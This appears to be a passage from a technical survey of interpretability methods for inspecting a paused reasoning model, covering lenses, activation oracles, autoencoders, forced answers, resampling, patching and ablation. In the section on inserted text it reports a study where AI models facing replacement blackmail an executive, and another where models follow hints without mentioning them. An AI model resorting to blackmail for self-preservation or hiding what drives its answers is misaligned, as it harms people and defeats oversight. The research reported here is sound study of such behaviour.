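To check the lens, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it. Just before the model named a sport, the lens listed "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer component with an equally strong rugby component, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, the swapped-in word reached the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials.

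Some success was inevitable, because the lens selects directions for their effect on output words. A harder test used concept directions found without the lens. The researchers split each direction into its J-space part, which held only 6 to 7% of the variance, and the remainder, then scaled both to the same strength. Swapping the J-space part put the new word in the top five in 59% of trials, against 5% for the remainder. When they also held the relevant J-space values fixed in every layer, swapping the remainder had no effect. Part of this gap also follows from how the lens works, but the result is still good evidence that the lens reads what the model is ready to report.

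A model can use information that the lens does not list. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model correctly gave an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared among the top lens words. When the model was asked about the part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. A word's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

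The basic lens is also limited to single tokens, so at a pause it could show that a model favours option B but might miss an answer of several tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of reading to longer phrases. It also includes a useful check, in which the candidate phrases stay fixed and the activation is replaced with one from elsewhere. If the ranking of the phrases barely changes, the reading does not depend on the activation.

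### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a prompt with a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question in ordinary English. After an early layer, the software adds an activation v from the inspected model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

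h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling keeps v from overwhelming the oracle, but it also discards the length of v, so the oracle sees only its direction.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples, in which it answered questions about a model's system prompt (its standing instructions), answered yes-or-no questions about texts, or predicted the tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it received. In the most demanding tests, it had to provide information that was absent from the text. For one of these tests, researchers had trained models to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read the models' internals.

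These tests matter because an oracle can succeed through text inversion, in which it reconstructs the original text from the activation and answers from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. If the observer pauses a model partway through a mathematics problem and asks the oracle for the model's current answer, the oracle may recover the problem and solve it itself. It could then give the right answer to the problem even if the paused model was heading for a wrong one.

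To rule out text inversion, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a name. On questions about details such as favourite foods and sports, accuracy was about 5% for an untrained reader, about 14% for oracles on open models, and 35% for the oracle on Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles could therefore recover information that was not in the prompt, but not reliably, since the open models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly. The oracles were not trained to express uncertainty and often answered when they had little evidence.

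*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) separates the two steps that an oracle combines. One component turns the activation back into text, and a separate language model answers the question from that text alone. The observer can read the recovered text to see whether it contained the answer, although the second model can still solve the problem itself.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder needs no labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the inspected model together. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a short description, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. The better the recovery, the higher the verbalizer's reward. The usual measure is the fraction of variance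 explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

Starting both parts as copies of the model produced nonsense, so they first learned from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised this to 0.6 to 0.8. A penalty for drifting too far from the initial writing style kept the descriptions readable.

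The reward doesn't require a description to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the activation. A library's shelf mark similarly identifies a book without describing its contents. A similar method by Chalnev, discussed in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), provides some evidence for this view. His descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better than the descriptions at classifying the same activations.

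The descriptions contain some false statements. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, the verbalizer might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions usually get the theme right even when the details are wrong, and that claims are more likely to be true if they recur at neighbouring tokens. The verbalizer started as a complete language model and learned to guess preceding text, so it can fill gaps with plausible details from its own knowledge.

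A description with a high FVE can also omit something important. In the J-lens experiments, the part of a concept that controlled the model's report accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. A description with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, so it could miss a part that size entirely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by editing them. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the verbalizer's description suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, changed related words to match, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's residual stream. The ending changed as intended about half the time. This shows that the edited direction affects the rhyme, but not that every claim in the description is true. Šekrst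 and Geld make the same objection to claims that a model believes it is being tested, since a state that tracked the artificial style of test prompts would pass the same checks.

A reader trained on one model may still work on a slightly altered version of it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused autoencoders on lightly fine-tuned models without retraining, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

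### Checks before relying on a reading

An observer using an oracle or a verbalizer should first check how much a reader could infer from the text alone. The observer can give the same language model the text up to the pause, without activations, and ask it the same question. In an informal test by Karvonen and colleagues, simple prompting of this sort already did well at detecting false statements. The observer can also give the reader an activation from another run on the same question, preferably one that ended in a different answer. If the reading stays the same, it probably comes from the question or from the reader's own knowledge.

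The held-out data for the probe that paused the run should be whole questions that were not used to train the probe or choose its layer. At least one set should come from a different source, because the probes that Xie and colleagues tested did much worse on unfamiliar questions.

A shuffled-label baseline measures how well the same procedure does when the labels no longer match the activations. The observer can build one by giving each run the commitment boundary of another run of similar length and retraining the probe. Any accuracy above chance then comes mainly from position in the text. Shuffling labels between individual sentences would make the baseline too easy to beat, because a model is more likely to have settled late in a run than early, and that shuffle would erase the pattern.

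This baseline would not have revealed the problem with the random BERT, because its activations did predict the labels. Detecting that problem requires a random-network baseline, in which the observer runs the same finished texts through randomised copies of the model and trains the same kind of probe on each copy. Suppose the real probe is right on 85% of held-out sentences, the probe with borrowed boundaries on 62%, and the best probe on a random copy on 78%. Position explains some of the accuracy and the wording of the text explains more, leaving 7 percentage points that depend on what the model learned in training.

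Even those 7 points could come from information that the model never uses. To test that, the observer has to change the activation on a fork and see whether the answer changes.

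## Asking the model a question during the pause

To check whether a paused model has settled on its answer, an observer can fork the run and force an answer by appending a request to the reasoning so far. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used the words "Therefore, the final answer is", followed by the opening of the box in which the model normally writes its answer.

An observer can get the model's answer to a multiple-choice question without having it generate any text. Boppana and colleagues applied the softmax function to the logits of the four option letters alone. The resulting probabilities always add up to 100%, even if the model gives most of its probability to another token, such as one that would continue the reasoning. An observer who uses this method should also log the four letters' total probability among all tokens.

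Most observers will discard the fork after reading the reply, which leaves the original run unaffected. An observer can instead resume with the request and the reply still in the text, but the run then continues from a context it would not have had without the pause.

### What the model would answer now

Let x be the text up to the pause and q the request. A forced answer a comes from the distribution P(a | x, q). Without the request, the model would first write some continuation c of its reasoning, and the chance of its ending with answer a is

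P(a | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) · P(a | x, c)

where the sum covers every possible continuation. The two distributions can differ widely. Suppose a model has reached option B through a faulty calculation and would notice the fault in 40% of continuations. A forced answer might be B 95% of the time, while the unasked model would end on B only about 60% of the time. In the Python problem described earlier, a forced answer before step 38 would probably have been the Python 2 answer that DeepSeek-R1 later dropped.

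A forced answer can also fail to show that the model has begun to shift toward a different answer. Bogdan and colleagues studied a model working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Five digits of four bits each suggest 20, which was the model's first answer. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. At sentence 13 the model started to convert the number to decimal, and continuations from that point reached 19 far more often. Forced answers did not reveal this shift, because the model had not yet done the calculation that would give it 19.

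The request also adds computation. Boppana and colleagues note that the model runs a few more forward passes before it gives a forced answer, and can use them to combine information from the earlier text. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists a similar limitation of early answering: asking for only the answer may lead to different processing from step-by-step reasoning. So even if every forced answer is B, the model may have worked out B in response to the request.

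### Three explanations for a matching answer

Suppose the observer pauses the running example after 30% of its reasoning, forces an answer, and gets B. The original run then finishes undisturbed and also answers B. The model may have reached B during the first 30%, or the question may be so easy that the model would have answered B without any reasoning. The request may also have prompted a guess that happened to match the final answer.

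More forks can distinguish between these explanations. The table gives invented counts of how many runs out of 100 of each kind might end on B.

| Type of run | Decided in the first 30% | Easy question | Prompted by the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer at 30% | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Unasked continuation from 30% | 98 | 98 | 60 |
| Forced answer before any reasoning | 40 | 95 | 40 |
| Unasked run from the beginning | 55 | 97 | 55 |

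Continuing the run many times from the pause without asking the question shows whether the question prompted the answer. If it did, many of the continuations end on other answers. A match with the original run then means little, because the original ending was a single draw from a distribution that gives B 60% of the time. Runs without the first 30% of the reasoning show whether the original problem was easy. If it was, they end on B anyway.

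Real results may be harder to sort. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) studies decisions that a model encodes before its reasoning begins. Such a decision would produce the same pattern as an easy question, even on a hard problem where B is wrong. Even if every unasked continuation ends on B, the model may not have had B at the pause, because the remaining reasoning may reliably lead there, as in the binary problem. The observer therefore needs forks with forced answers to test whether the model can already give B, and forks with unasked continuations to test whether the run was heading for B.

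The observer can also check the result by changing the request. If allowing the reply "undecided" lowers the share of B from 97% to 50%, the original wording caused many of those answers. The commitment boundary that Scalena and colleagues measured matters too, because a match at 30% usually comes before it for gpt-oss-20b but after it for gemma-4-26B.

### The original early-answering test

Forced answers began as a way to test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer or merely follows a conclusion it has already reached. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 100 samples of reasoning from a 175-billion-parameter model at Anthropic for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut each sample off after each sentence in turn, asked for the most likely answer at that point, and compared it with the answer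 after the full reasoning.

They then plotted agreement against the share of the reasoning that remained and measured the area above the curve. An area of zero means that cutting the reasoning never changed the answer. The table also includes a second test, in which another language model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake and the original model continued from there.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Area, early answering | Area, added mistakes |
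|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time without any reasoning, so its forced and final answers matched mostly because the questions were easy. On LogiQA, reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy. A forced answer that differs from the final one therefore shows that the later reasoning affected the answer, but not that it improved it.

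On all eight tasks, adding mistakes changed more answers than early answering did. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the model sampled a fresh continuation after each mistake.

### Why one continuation is not enough

If 60% of continuations end on B, a single continuation is not enough to estimate that share. With S independent continuations, the standard error of an observed share p is about √(p(1 − p)/S). For a share of 60%, that is about 15 percentage points with 10 continuations and 5 with 100.

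Bogdan and colleagues chose ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 25 to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. The researchers sampled 100 continuations from each sentence, or about 14,400 for an average solution. They also forced the model to answer 100 times at each sentence.

The two methods gave different results for which sentences matter. Forced answers changed most after calculations, while the endings of resampled runs depended more on sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt. This makes sense if a plan usually determines which calculations follow. The run's likely ending changes when the model adopts the plan, but the forced answer changes only once the model has done the calculation.

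A resampled sentence often repeats the original in other words, which would hide the original's importance. Bogdan and colleagues therefore compared continuations that included the original sentence with those in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning. They measured the original sentence's importance as the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found single tokens at which GPT-3.5 switched from low to high confidence in a final answer. But with few samples, random variation can look like such a switch. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) generated 1.77 billion tokens to measure this variation in two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions. They sampled 200 continuations for each likely next token, at every token for one model and every sentence for the other.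 As expected, the noise fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. With more samples, the curves of answer probability became smooth except at a few forking points, where the likely answer changed suddenly.

Because the curves are mostly smooth, an observer can pool samples from neighbouring positions. In one test by Bigelow and colleagues, pooling made 5 samples per position about as accurate as 25. At the largest forks, however, the pooled estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones. Sampling only every 16 tokens missed most of the change at a fork, so an observer should sample at closely spaced positions around the pause. The method's 90% error ranges are also unreliable, and contained the reference value only 48 to 64% of the time.

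### Predicting the endings from activations

Resampling takes far more computation than forcing an answer. Solutions in the study by Bogdan and colleagues averaged 4,208 tokens. For a solution of that length, 100 continuations from the 30% mark would take about 295,000 tokens. A probe could avoid most of this computation if the activations already contain information about the possible endings.

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Llama-3.2 3B's activations to predict the distribution of its final answers, which they had estimated by resampling. On ten algebra problems, the average KL divergence between prediction and estimate was 0.11 at layer 8, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. Probes that predicted Llama's answers from Gemma-2 2B's activations on the same text reached 0.19. Much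 of the information is therefore available from the text, but Llama's own activations seem to add some.

That last comparison is weaker than it looks. Gemma is the smaller model, so its activations may represent the problem less well. The held-out data also consisted of tokens rather than whole problems, which usually makes a probe look more accurate than it is. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) supports the general result for other behaviours. Its linear probes predicted how likely a reasoning model was to show a behaviour later, and did better than a guess based on the average in every setting studied.

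Zur and colleagues also tried to steer the model towards a different answer. In their main example, steering often worked until the model wrote "loss". The distribution of endings then shifted sharply, and steering almost stopped working. Across token positions, steering success correlated with the original probability of the target answer (correlation 0.57). The steering tests covered only four examples, so they offer limited support for using resistance to steering as a sign that a model has settled on an answer.

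### Text the model would not have written

A researcher's request is usually text that the model would not have produced at that point. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters, using a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that a company plans to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or similar thoughts into the models' reasoning to see whether this would prevent the blackmail.

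Some sentences were handwritten, and others came from different models or from the same model's other runs. These had little effect on the blackmail rate. The researchers also resampled the model at the same point and kept a sentence with the intended meaning. The resampled sentences had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail.

The immediate effects differed less. The model ignored 24 to 28% of the outside sentences and 11% of its own, but it changed its plan after 62 to 65% of the outside sentences and 67% of its own. A handwritten sentence can therefore change the next few lines without changing the ending. If a handwritten sentence expressing doubt has no effect on blackmail, doubt may still influence it, because the model may have soon moved on from that wording.

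On mathematics problems, the pattern partly reversed. The model ignored only 9% of handwritten sentences but 32% of its own, although its own sentences had a slightly stronger average effect on the text that followed. The model is therefore unlikely to ignore a question left in a mathematical run.

Removing text is difficult too, because a model may write the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer reappeared. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them barely changed the final decision.

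Inserted text can also influence a run without leaving an obvious trace. Macar and colleagues gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" and selected runs in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the first part of each run's reasoning into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they copied more sentences, so the hint had biased many steps slightly. Likewise, an observer's question may change a resumed run even if the model never mentions it.

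### When the question stays in the run

In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) studied questions that a model asks about its own reasoning. Their software pauses a "student" model and has it write several possible questions. For each question, a probe reads the student's last-layer activations before and after it and predicts how often the run will end correctly. If the lowest prediction is 60% or less, the software sends the question with the highest prediction to a "teacher", usually another copy of the same model. The student then rewrites the current step with the teacher's reply in its context.

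The probe's predictions were fairly well calibrated even before the teacher replied, and they were best when the probe had activations from both before and after the question. Asking was therefore useful as a measurement, but using the replies to correct the student was much less successful.

In the more selective version, the software checked the probe only at steps that a separate scoring model rated as weak. It intervened in 539 of 3,839 cases, and in 277 of these the student's usual answer had been wrong. Averaging the published results for all 539 cases gives a rise in accuracy of 7.4 percentage points where the student had been wrong, a fall of 7.4 points where it had been right, and a net gain of 0.22 points. A less selective version lowered accuracy by 1.31 points in the cases where it intervened.

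Luo and colleagues suggest that the student treats the interruption as a sign that something is wrong. The teacher's replies on one set of mathematics problems fit this explanation. In the mode without long reasoning, the teacher corrected the student in only 5.7% of replies and confirmed what it had written in 24.6%. Most replies did neither.

Regression to the mean may explain part of the symmetry, because Luo and colleagues sorted the cases by the same baseline answers they used to measure the change. Even without a question, students that were right every time would tend to do slightly worse in new attempts, and students that were wrong every time slightly better. The net gain for all 539 cases does not depend on this sorting, but the separate figures for harm and rescue do. To measure harm and rescue, an observer would need to resume forks from the same pauses with and without the question,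 and sort the cases using a separate set of baseline runs.

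## Changing an activation during the pause

The observer can test whether a paused model uses the information a probe detects by changing an activation on some forks, letting them continue, and comparing their endings with those of unaltered forks. In the running example, the observer might change the residual stream after one layer at the paused position and measure the share of forks that still end on option B.

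Changing an activation usually has effects the observer did not intend, and later layers may respond in ways that hide or exaggerate the original activation's role.

### Five ways to change an activation

In the table, z is the original activation, z_src is the activation at the same place in another run (the source), and z′ is the new value.

| Intervention | New value | Question |
|---|---|---|
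| Full patching | z′ = z_src | Does this activation carry what makes the two runs end differently? |
| Subspace patching | z′ = W⁻¹[(I − D)Wz + DWz_src] | Does this part of the activation carry one particular property? |
| Mean-difference patching | z′ = z + (μ_A − μ_B) | Does the average difference between two classes turn class B into class A? |
| Ablation | z′ = a, a value with no information about the input | How much does the model lose without this component's information? |
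| Steering | z′ = z + αv | Does more or less of the direction v change the output as expected? |

Suppose the source run worked on the same question and ended on option C. If full patching makes the fork switch to C, the patched vector was enough to cause the switch, but it also carried every other difference between the two runs. If the fork stays with B, the vector may still have contained the answer, because later layers also read the keys and values of earlier positions, which come from the original run.

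Subspace patching transfers one property from a source activation to the original and leaves the other properties unchanged. In distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Geiger and colleagues, an invertible matrix W transforms the activation so that the property occupies a few coordinates. The matrix D selects those coordinates, with ones on its diagonal for them and zeros everywhere else. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers whose sum encodes the answer, and W converts them into their sum and difference. The original (4, 2) becomes (6, 2), and the source (1, 0) becomes (1, 1). Replacing the original's sum with the source's gives (1, 2), which W⁻¹ converts back to (1.5, −0.5).

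The observer doesn't know W in advance. A simple program specifies what the model should output if the property had a different value, and training adjusts W, with the model's own weights frozen, until patched runs produce that output. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new patched runs with the right output. Training can produce any W that makes the patch work, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that a patch can work through directions along which activations don't vary at all on ordinary inputs.

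Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two class averages, μ_A and μ_B. Steering does the same with any direction v and any strength α. The effect of steering depends heavily on the prompt. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary notes, describes two features that both respond to the word "green". Suppressing the first changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, while suppressing the second left it unchanged. But when the model was asked for the hexadecimal code for green, suppressing the second feature changed its answer to the code for blue. So if steering along a "settled" direction changes nothing, the observer may have chosen a question that the direction doesn't affect.

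### What to put in place of an ablated component

Ablation is meant to remove information, but every replacement value also introduces some. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes what the component had computed about the input. Spoofing makes later layers respond as if the input were different, or puts them in a state that never occurred in training.

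Suppose a component outputs 9 on half of all inputs and 11 on the other half. Zero ablation replaces both with 0, which is far from anything later layers normally receive. Mean ablation replaces them with 10, which is closer but also never occurs. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another input, so the value is always one the component normally produces. Half the time, though, that value is wrong for the current input and may conflict with what other components have written to the residual stream.

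Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argmin_a E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the model's normal output, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. No replacement that ignores the input has a lower expected loss than a*, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average over constants, and a* is the constant with the lowest expected loss. The observer finds a* by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

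They compared the methods on indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test for GPT-2 small, an early language model. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", and the correct next word is "John". For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resampling and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. All four methods remove the same information, so the extra loss from the other three comes from spoofing. By this measure, spoofing caused almost nine-tenths of the loss from zero ablation for the median component.

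*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a reduced model needed more components to keep working when zeros replaced the removed ones (zero ablation).

One weakness of optimal ablation is that its definition doesn't keep a* close to values the component normally produces. Counterfactual ablation instead takes the replacement from a nearly identical prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. On IOI, optimal ablation's ranking of components had a correlation of 0.907 with the counterfactual ranking, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. But counterfactual ablation needs two prompts that match almost token by token, which is rarely possible after a model has written a thousand tokens of reasoning. An observer of such a run could replace the activation with an average over other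 runs at a similar stage and check whether the conclusion holds under resampling.

### How two natural states can combine into an unnatural one

Even if every number in a patched activation comes from an ordinary run, the combination may be new. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, prove this with a circle. Suppose the natural activations of a class fill a disc with centre c and radius r. The points c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r) both lie on its edge. A patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other produces c + (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

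√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

so it lies well outside the disc. Many other pairs of points give a patched activation that stays inside, but an observer who tries enough pairs will eventually leave the disc. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid the problem.

Grant and colleagues then measured how far three common methods move activations from natural ones in language models. They ran mean-difference patching on Llama-3-8B-Instruct at four token positions in each of 100 contexts. On the same model, they replaced 2,000 activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. For DAS, they used 1,000 patched activations from a published experiment. They compared each set with the natural activations it was meant to imitate, using the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance the points of one set would have to move to match the other. As a baseline,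 they compared natural activations with each other. The distances for all three methods exceeded the baseline. Such patches still often change behaviour as intended, and Grant and colleagues stress that the divergence doesn't by itself invalidate the methods.

Stronger interventions probably diverge more. The same paper mentions patching experiments that multiplied a feature's value by up to 15.

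### A small circuit worked by hand

A circuit with four inputs and three units shows what divergence can do to a conclusion. Each unit computes a weighted sum, and the ReLU function replaces negative results with zero:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75z₁ + 0.25z₂ + 0.5z₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(z₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations, which average to μ_A = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and μ_B = (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B. Mean-difference patching therefore adds μ_A − μ_B = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) to each class B activation.

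| State | Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Either patched case, projected | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

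Both patched activations get a positive score, so an observer who looked only at the output would count two successes. In case 1, the entire score comes from u₃, which is inactive on all four natural activations, so the patch produces class A through a pathway the circuit never uses on its own. In case 2, the score comes from u₁, which the circuit does use for class A. But u₁ is positive here only because the fourth number is 0.5, and that number is always zero in class A.

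As a check, Grant and colleagues project the patched activations onto the convex hull of class A, which is the set of all weighted averages of its natural activations. Class A has two natural activations, so the hull is the line segment (t, 1 − t, 1, 0) for t between 0 and 1. Both patched activations project to its midpoint, where the score is zero and the switch to class A disappears. They take this as confirmation that divergence caused the original effect.

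The projection is weaker evidence than it seems, because the midpoint is not a natural activation either. The midpoint is also the only point on the segment with a score of zero, since u₁ is positive when t > 0.5 and u₂ is positive when t < 0.5. At any other point on the segment, the circuit would have output class A. The activity of u₃, which can be measured without a projection, is better evidence that the first patch used an unnatural route.

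### When divergence matters

Grant and colleagues call a unit, direction or small circuit a hidden pathway if it is inactive on natural activations in a given context but becomes active and affects behaviour under an intervention. In the example, u₃ is a hidden pathway.

Other divergence is harmless. Let f be everything the network computes after the intervention. A change v is in the behavioural null-space if

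f(z + v) = f(z)

for every natural activation z under study. For example, if later layers respond only to whether a number is positive, a patch can change it from 5 to 1 without affecting the output, even if 1 never occurs together with the rest of that activation.

Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on what the observer wants to claim. A change in the null space doesn't affect the final output, but it may alter values in intermediate layers, so it can still mislead an observer studying those layers. An observer may also deliberately move an activation outside its natural distribution to confirm that a direction has no effect.

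In another of their examples, a layer computes y = z₁ − z₂ + 0.5z₃ + 0.5z₄, and the sign of y decides the output. On natural inputs, z₁ and z₂ are always equal, so they cancel. The original activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and the source activation (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. If the observer patches only z₂, the result is (1, 3, 1, 1), which also gives y = −1. This supports the claim that changing z₂ can reverse the decision, but not the claim that the layer normally uses z₂ to decide. Grant and colleagues think such perfect cancellation is unlikely in practical models, though similar cases could arise when inputs vary in only a few directions.

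Divergence can also have effects that appear only in some contexts, which they call dormant behavioural changes. Suppose the circuit above feeds a final choice between three classes with these scores:

A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B: 0.25

C: u₃ + k − 1

The number k comes from the context. In patched case 1, u₃ is 0.5, so A and B tie at 0.25 and the tie-breaking rule selects A. Class C scores k − 0.5 and wins once k exceeds 0.75. Without the patch, u₃ is zero and C wins only if k exceeds 1.25. An observer who tested the patch only in contexts with k below 0.75 would see the intended switch to A and miss the new sensitivity to context.

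No one can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence outside the null-space and trying each intervention in several contexts. They also suggest checking which units an intervention switches on.

### Training a patch to stay close to natural activations

For DAS, an observer can discourage divergence while training W. Grant and colleagues add a penalty called the counterfactual latent loss:

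L_CL = ½‖z′ − z_CL‖² − ½ cos(z′, z_CL)

Here z_CL is the average of natural activations that have the properties the patched activation should have. If a patch should change the answer from B to C and leave the topic unchanged, the average is taken over natural activations with answer C and the same topic. The penalty shrinks as z′ gets closer to this average in position and direction. The observer chooses the penalty's weight relative to the usual training goal.

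In a published DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, small penalty weights reduced the divergence without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy. A second test used artificial activations with ten classes and two known features. Training on behaviour alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along the feature dimensions, while training only on a modified penalty gave 0.007. Accuracy was above 99% in both cases, so it would not have revealed the difference by itself.

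When the researchers applied a trained W to classes it had not been trained on, runs with more divergence tended to have lower accuracy. Across 30 training runs on artificial data, divergence statistically explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. The runs used different training goals, so other differences between the goals may account for part of this relationship.

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence does not rule out hidden pathways, and that the penalty cannot distinguish harmful divergence from harmless divergence. The modified version has worked only in simple artificial settings. A penalty that pulls activations towards a class average could also pull them away from any state the network produces. In the worked circuit, for example, the average of class A is the midpoint (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the circuit does not assign to class A.

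### Self-repair

Later layers can also compensate for a change, which hides part of a component's role. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 18, attention layer 20 compensated, which they named the Hydra effect. They also found that some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, lower it less after an ablation. In the middle layers of their model, where compensation was strongest, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

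Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for single attention heads. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct token, and

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Experiments found self-repair in several model families on ordinary training text, but it varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the lost direct effect, so the model did better without the head. An observer therefore cannot correct an ablation result by multiplying it by a fixed factor.

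Possibly 30% of the measured self-repair came from the final normalisation, without any component responding to the ablation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream contributes more to the logits. If the correct token has a logit of 20, shrinking the divisor by 2% adds about 0.4 to it. On the tokens where one head in a small model mattered most, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases with resampling and in every case with zero ablation.

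Compensation by other heads can almost completely hide the importance of a group of heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) re-examined IOI in GPT-2 small, where three "name mover" heads help to write the correct name. The correct name's logit is normally 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. Removing all three heads reduced this difference by only 0.28, because other heads made up for most of the loss. Earlier research had identified eight backup heads, which are hard to detect in the intact model because ablating one alone may change very little.

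Their method therefore measures each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking separated the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, while the best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave an AUROC of only 0.40, so the backups were responding to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for an image model, where compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the change.

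Removing a circuit doesn't always reveal a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing the main circuit for recognising living things from four models and searching again. The search found no compact backup, though it could have missed one spread over many connections.

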